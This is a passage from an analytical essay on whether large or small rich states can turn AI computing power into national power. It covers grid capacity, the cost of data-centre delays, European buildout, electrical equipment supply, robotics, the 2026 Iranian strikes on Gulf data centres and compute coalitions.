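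But homes and factories already use most of the electricity a country generates, so its total output is a poor guide to how many data centres it can add. Companies can also build abroad. An American company short of power in Virginia can try Canada or Finland, provided it can take its chips there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, which puts them well ahead of China.

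Spare capacity is closer to what a developer needs. Miller cited analyses that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. The IEA expects the world's data centres to have 226 gigawatts of installed capacity by then, so if China had the chips, it could in principle power them all.

Spare grid capacity also depends on when customers use electricity. Engineers design a grid for its busiest hours, so much of it is unused for most of the year. According to an IEA estimate that the Carnegie report cites, if data centres could reduce their demand 1 per cent of the time, the American and European grids could take on about 110 gigawatts of new data centres. That is about twice the capacity of all American data centres in 2025. Operators could run on batteries during those hours or move work to another region. This would cost them money, since expensive chips earn nothing while idle,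 but far less than waiting years for a new transmission line.

The American difficulty is mostly in supplying power quickly enough. Miller told the senators that large data centres in Virginia could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem is power, not a surplus of chips.

Still, the evidence so far does not show that the United States is losing its lead because of its grid. In 2025, when Miller testified, American data centres increased their electricity use by 41 terawatt-hours, about three-fifths of the world's growth, and Chinese ones by 15. American use would probably have grown faster with a better grid, so Miller is right that power is a constraint. But a shortage of chips evidently held China back more than the grid held back the United States.

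American developers have partly avoided the queues for grid connections by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. This is difficult to engineer because an AI data centre's demand can swing by half within a second. The IEA found that a reliable supply takes 30 to 70 per cent more generating equipment than would be needed just to match the site's demand. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Most operators treat on-site gas as a temporary supply until they are connected to the grid.

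### What a year's delay costs

The Carnegie report estimates the value of speed in dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They estimated building costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus the value of the business at the end of that period. They averaged the results for a site that waits for the grid and one that starts on its own gas power. In the United States, they estimated that the data centre is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

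| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate (compared with Finland's) | $60 million |

Most of the loss from delay comes from discounting. Money that arrives later is worth less to an investor, and the model reduces its value by about 6 per cent a year. Delaying the whole $10 billion by a year reduces its value to $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million, which is close to the model's result.

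A sovereign fund that accepts a 3 per cent return would lose only half as much. But the model values computing time at its rental price, and a company racing to train a better AI system would lose more than that if a rival finished first. The report discusses this loss but does not estimate it.

Electricity prices matter less than one might expect because chips are so expensive. IT equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building a site and is priced much the same everywhere, while electricity costs less than a tenth of an American site's revenue. However, the order of the top two rows depends on cheap American power. British industry pays about three times as much, so by simple proportion doubling the price there would cost around $1.3 billion, far more than a year's delay. Time therefore matters more than price in countries where electricity is already fairly cheap, which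 include most of the places where developers want to build.

The time from a project's approval to its first running chips, known as time to power, varies almost twofold between countries. The estimates are about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking of countries by the value of a data centre closely matches the order of these times. The UAE comes first, with a data centre worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada take the next two places, India is fifth and Germany is last.

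Small changes in how long projects take would reorder the list. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects took nine months less, but would fall to fifth if they took a year more. India would rise to second if its projects took a year less. The war in the Gulf could delay the UAE's projects by a year and a half, which would put it fourth.

Population does not determine this order, since the UAE, with about 11 million people, and Finland, with fewer than 6 million, both rank above India. The report attributes the UAE's speed to officials who can order state-owned utilities to put AI first. An American project may have to satisfy several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and a local government. China's government can also override local objections, so the advantage seems to come from central control rather than small size. Finland manages without such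 control because it processes permits in parallel and has built plenty of wind power.

Size does give the United States one advantage, because developers can choose among fifty states with different rules and go to the most welcoming. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Texas also lets new power plants connect before the grid has finished its upgrades, and limits their output when the lines are full. Connecting a plant takes two to three years in Texas, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. A small country with a single grid and a single set of rules has no alternative location to offer a developer when something goes wrong. American developers may be losing some of their choice, since legislators in Georgia and Oklahoma, two lightly regulated states, have proposed bills to block new data centres.

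The two-month difference between the UAE and the United States is too small to rely on heavily. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-high confidence in their US estimate, which draws on 20 large projects. Projects that generated their own power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 because queues are getting longer, which gives the average of 24 months. Their confidence in the estimates for the other countries is moderate to low, and the UAE figure depends largely on Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. The model does not include China, Singapore or Norway.

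The size of the model's data centre is a more serious limit. A hundred megawatts was enough for the largest AI sites in mid-2024, but by March 2026 the largest was about ten times as big. According to the paper, the finances are similar at a gigawatt because most costs grow in proportion to the number of chips. That is reasonable, but the electricity is harder to supply at that scale. At full load a 100-megawatt centre uses about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, around half a per cent of the UAE's consumption, which a well-run utility can supply quickly. The five-gigawatt campus would need fifty times as much. The six Gulf monarchies together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the report expresses doubt that they could host the volume of computing the world will want.

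A small state can therefore supply power sooner than a large one, as long as its projects are small compared with its grid. Training the best models now takes sites so large that total generation begins to matter again, at least for a country that wants several. Running models is easier to accommodate because a country can spread the work over many ordinary data centres and add more as its grid grows.

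Singapore has reached its limit much sooner. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 megawatts. At full load, that capacity would use 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, or about 3 per cent of the country's electricity. It would supply only two of Carnegie's model centres, although Singapore has the money for many more.

### Europe's slow building

Size and wealth have not made the European Union a leading location for AI. It has about 450 million people, one of the world's largest economies and well over half as much electricity as the United States, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5 per cent. They also found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI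 company Anthropic.

The EU's programme has moved more slowly than the Abilene site. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and in June 2025 it received 76 expressions of interest in building them. That month, the Abilene site got its first Nvidia chips. By December it was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. By June 2026, more than a year after the Commission announced the programme, nobody had started building a gigafactory.

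Private developers can also wait years to connect a new data centre to the grid: up to ten in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and three to five in Spain. According to the IEA, data centres' electricity use grew by 6 per cent in Europe as a whole in 2025 and by 22 per cent in the United States.

Slow grid connections may not be the whole explanation. None of the hyperscalers is European, and American companies have good reasons to build their biggest sites at home first. Faster connections might mainly have brought Europe more American-owned data centres. A defender of the large-state argument could add that the EU is not a state, and that it has the resources of a large country but cannot direct them because its 27 governments make their own decisions about permits and grids. That is a fair defence, but it means that resources alone are not enough.

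The IEA reports that the EU's planned data centre projects now amount to 2.3 times its existing capacity, and the Commission wants to triple that capacity within five to seven years. Europe 2031 forecasts that AI data centres across the continent will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would still be only slightly above 5 per cent, because other regions are building too. In that forecast, France has 37 per cent of Europe's AI compute in 2031, helped by nuclear power and by sites the government has already prepared for quick connection. Norway and Germany have 9 per cent each, although Germany has about fifteen times as many people.

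## Factories, wide use and defence: turning computing power into national power

A country with chips and electricity can run AI models and still gain little national power from them. To expand its computing capacity, it needs heavy electrical equipment that few factories make. It also needs data centres that can survive a war and an economy that can use the models.

### Turbines, transformers and batteries

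A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. Transformers raise the voltage so that the electricity can travel long distances, then lower it again at the data centre. Power electronics, which are semiconductor switches built for large currents, convert the electricity there into the steady low voltage that chips need. Batteries take over if the supply fails.

GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. By 2025 they had so many orders that a new customer could usually expect delivery only around the end of the decade. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American buyers of large transformers faced an average wait of about two and a half years in 2025, and that imports made up about 80 per cent of US supply. So the United States, which builds the most data centres, relies on foreign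 factories for power equipment too, many of them in mid-sized allies such as South Korea.

Its dependence on China concerns newer equipment. China dominates much of the "electrotech stack" of batteries, power electronics and their embedded software, according to *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. The think tank is equally worried that the US government will overreact and delay the equipment its grid needs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) reports that China exported 114 gigawatts of solar panels in the first half of 2023. In a sunny country, panels produce on average about a fifth of their rated power, so those six months of exports could generate some 200 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the 117 terawatt-hours that all the data centres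 in China used in 2025.

A rich desert state can buy electrical equipment without an American licence. In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned company Masdar is building a solar plant to supply one gigawatt day and night, using 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries from Chinese companies. If China stopped selling, the plant would keep working. A transformer lasts for decades, while a chip falls far behind the best within a few years, so a country has more time to replace a lost supplier of electrical equipment than a lost supplier of chips.

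Buyers can also pay to shorten the wait. The transformer for a 100-megawatt data centre costs a few million dollars, while a three-month delay to such a site costs $178 million in the Carnegie model. A developer can therefore pay several times the normal price for earlier delivery and still save money, and a sovereign fund can do this as easily as Amazon can. But this makes other buyers wait longer. Only countries with the factories and trained workers can increase the total supply of transformers, and these are industrial countries of various sizes.

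### Robots and the size of the economy

Suppose a country's yearly output is Y, its people use AI for a share u of their work, and AI makes that work more productive by a fraction g. The gain in output is then roughly

Y·u·g

AI that makes existing work more productive adds the most output, in absolute terms, where there is already the most work. American output is about $30 trillion a year. If Americans use AI for 30 per cent of their work (u) and it makes that work 20 per cent more productive (g), both figures invented for illustration, the United States gains $1.8 trillion a year, or 6 per cent of its output. The UAE's output is about $550 billion. If Emiratis use AI for twice as large a share of their work, with the same productivity gain, the UAE gains $66 billion, or 12 per cent of its output. The American economy would still be 52 times the size of the Emirati one, down from 55 times.

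China's government appears to reason this way. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. "If everything boiled down to compute", he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage. He thinks China is competing in several other areas, partly because it lacks the chips to win on computing power.

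*Voltcraft* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues for the American Enterprise Institute, gives compute more weight. Fedasiuk explained on the podcast Faster, Please! in August that models are getting cheaper to run, but a country that wants to use them everywhere still needs "tons of compute". He therefore sees the contest as being over who can build and install compute around the world. The report finds that the American-led industry makes about 20 times as much compute as China's. By 2028 the American-led industry may make only eight times as many chips, and China could meet a third of its own demand.

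That sounds far better for China than Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output could be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. The two forecasts measure different things, since Epoch AI compares two companies by computing power and assumes that Huawei gets no foreign memory. Fedasiuk warned that the answer depends on whether one counts chips, the electricity they use or the calculations they perform. Both forecasts put China well behind in compute, and its prospects depend more on what its factories can do with the compute it has.

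In the effective-workforce sum, b is close to zero for bricklaying until somebody builds a bricklaying machine. Kai-Fu Lee predicted in 2025 that China would lead in robotics because its supply chains make the hardware cheaply. Chan's testimony supports him. Chinese makers of electric cars, phones and batteries already produce many of the parts a robot needs, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoid robots on their assembly lines. American companies have some of the best software for robots and self-driving cars, but Chan doubts that they can match China's production.

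Sales of humanoid robots support this so far. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, puts Chinese companies' share of the world market at close to 90 per cent in 2025. Two of them, Unitree and AgiBot, sold more than 5,000 robots each, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. Parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as parts for a Chinese one.

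Scale alone could explain much of that cost gap. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by about a fifth each time total production doubles. A twentyfold difference in output is a little over four doublings, which would make the smaller producer's robots about 2.6 times as expensive. But one year's sales are only a rough measure of total production, and some of China's advantage must come from parts that its car industry had already made cheap.

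The market for humanoid robots is still tiny, so ordinary industrial robots, mostly jointed arms that weld, lift and assemble, are a better measure of what factories use now. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, published these installation figures for 2024. The last column shows installations relative to population.

| Country | Robots installed in 2024 | Share of world | Per million people |
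|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 54% | 210 |
| Japan | 44,500 | 8% | 360 |
| United States | 34,200 | 6% | 100 |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 6% | 590 |
| Germany | 27,000 | 5% | 320 |

China's total supports the large-state argument, but America's does not, because South Korea installed almost as many robots with less than a sixth of the population. Singapore is second only to South Korea in robots per factory worker. A small country can automate thoroughly if it already has factories. Norway and the Emirates have relatively little manufacturing to automate, and even with their wealth they cannot quickly develop the engineers and suppliers a robot industry needs. They could buy foreign companies, as a Chinese buyer did in 2016 with Kuka, a leading German robot maker, but the factories and most of the skills would stay abroad.

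Manufacturing capacity may matter more to military power than the quality of the AI. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cheap battery-powered drones built largely from consumer technology now cause the overwhelming majority of casualties in Ukraine. According to the RUSI commentary, military robots of all kinds will probably use many of the same motors, batteries and sensors as civilian ones. A government that can run an excellent model but has to import every drone is in a weak position in a long war, unless its allies keep supplying it.

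Manufacturing, however, is only one way to turn computing power into output. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rates China as dominant in connected devices, but the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in digital applications and services. Small rich states mostly sell services, such as banking and shipping insurance, and can sell them worldwide. If AI improves services much sooner than physical work, the early gains could favour these states more than China.

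### The war with Iran

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the OpenAI site near Abu Dhabi, and showed its location on a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, confirmed that the site is near an air base that houses US troops. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain that Iran said it had hit with missiles.

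By mid-September Amazon still could not restore its damaged Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, and its customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). These were ordinary cloud data centres, and Iran has not so far destroyed a large AI cluster.

The UAE has kept building but, according to Reuters, is revising its plan to put all five gigawatts on one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials now favour a network of sites across the country, some of them underground or inside mountains, with interceptors against drones and missiles. The first gigawatt, which costs $30 billion, is going ahead at the original site. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

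Physical protection for data centres looks affordable. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, quotes an estimate that walls and blast-proof panels add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre, or about $2 billion at most for the first gigawatt. The estimate comes from a company that sells such panels, and it excludes air defence, which can cost much more.

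Investors have reacted unevenly. In July MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever. Amazon and Microsoft are adding capacity in Saudi Arabia. An adviser to data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign ones were waiting. OpenAI may also be hesitating. It had agreed to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to the Wall Street Journal story *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

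Josh You wrote Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) in April, before the July strikes. It rates the risk from a long war as low for Asian chip factories and American data centres, medium to high for data centres in the Gulf, and highest for Gulf investment. Chip factories can pay almost any price for energy. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. Gulf investors get their money from oil and gas, and the war had largely closed the strait through which most of that oil and gas leaves.

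You also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres, because its states produce only around 2 per cent of world output and have small workforces and power grids. He estimated their AI investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, in an industry that may soon spend more than a trillion. The evidence since then fits his forecast fairly well, except that Gulf money has held up better than he feared.

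Any state within reach of a capable enemy, large or small, has this weakness. Iran attacked these data centres because they were American and within range. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military intervention, argues that the US government made them dual-use by running military work on them. Neither reason has much to do with population. Ukraine has repeatedly hit oil refineries deep inside Russia, the largest country in the world, and nobody has attacked a data centre in Singapore.

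Small states find it harder to recover from attacks. Everywhere in the UAE is within a few hundred kilometres of Iran, so spreading the sites out gives Iran more targets to hit but puts none out of reach. Losing a gigawatt would remove most of the UAE's planned AI capacity for the next few years, but only a few per cent of the United States' total.

### The best case for small rich states

One can argue that a small state doesn't need to match a superpower in chips, factories and missiles. It could use models that others have trained, adopt AI faster than anyone else, trade money and land for chips, and join with countries in the same position.

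Using open-weight models gives a small state the most independence. Chan told the House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A government can keep a model it has downloaded, but the next version may not be free. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download. But he told Faster, Please! that American open-weight competitors were appearing, so a small state might still have a choice of suppliers.

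If free releases stopped, countries that rely on them would quickly fall further behind. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, a competitor could do the same work a year later for about a thirteenth of the cost, though a country with an old model could still get the part of that saving that comes from better chips. An old model can still draft contracts, but it is much less useful against an attacker with a newer one, so operators of banks, hospitals and water systems want the best model they can get for cyber defence. Open-weight models therefore make a state independent in routine work but leave it exposed in the contests where power matters most.

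Small rich states already lead in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft estimated that at the end of 2025 about 64 per cent of working-age people in the UAE used AI, 61 per cent in Singapore and 46 per cent in Norway, compared with 28 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China. Microsoft bases its estimates on adjusted data from its own products, so it may miss many Chinese users. Even on these figures, the United States has some 60 million users, about ten times as many as the UAE, and China has about 150 million.

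High AI use per head should make a small country richer, and it may improve its civil service and attract companies, but it gives the government little power over anyone else. If the models run in a foreign company's cloud, heavy use also makes the country more dependent, because losing access would disrupt more of its work. Many small states would happily accept becoming richer without becoming more powerful.

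A government can try to secure a supply of chips by hosting data centres in return. In its agreement with the United States, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. Earlier reports said that in return it could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. If all were of the GB300 generation, they would equal about 1.25 million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

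If each gigawatt cost as much as the first, five would require $150 billion at home and another $150 billion in the United States, together about as much as Mubadala owns. The American half is an investment that may earn a good return, but it puts half the compute under another government's control.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. In 2026 the US government eased its rules so that G42 and some other companies could buy chips without asking permission each time, but in November it restored licence requirements for the group of countries that includes the Emirates. Fedasiuk would like American hyperscalers to run the data centres abroad and reserve part of their capacity for American customers. In a shortage, the host country may then be served after those customers. Winston Ma, an AI investor at New York University, warned in the report by Fattah and colleagues that Gulf projects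 could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from American companies.

Still, the Emirates have money to bargain with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and decided to seek some of it despite his moral reservations, according to You. Fedasiuk suggests that Singapore's developers might deserve chips before some customers in Iowa, so that they build on American rather than Chinese technology. A small state gains influence this way while two large ones compete for it. It has that influence within an alliance, and loses much of it if it can no longer credibly turn to the other side, as the UAE found when it had to give up its Chinese partners.

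Pooling resources goes furthest towards overcoming small size. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies build AI capacity together. Money would not be the main obstacle, even for a group without the United States. The funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, by You's count, and Norway's holds about $2 trillion. If all five spent 3 per cent a year on compute, they would have $210 billion. That is nearly a third of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend in 2026. (The four Gulf states are not democracies, so they would hardly fit in the coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose.)

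A group of countries without the United States would still need chips covered by American export law. To avoid this, it would have to include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and persuade them to risk angering the United States, their main ally. Fedasiuk expects Europe's attempt to build independent AI technology to be very expensive and to work poorly. The best precedent for a successful joint effort is Airbus, which several European governments set up in 1970 because none of their aircraft makers could compete with American companies on its own. Airbus took more than thirty years to deliver more airliners than Boeing.

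A coalition could build much sooner if the United States were a member, and countries such as Finland and Canada would bring fast permits and spare electricity. Their influence would depend on the coalition's rules. A small member would gain more from a right to a fixed share of the compute, which the United States could not suspend on its own, than from a seat at meetings. Without such a right, the members' electricity and money would mostly add to American power.
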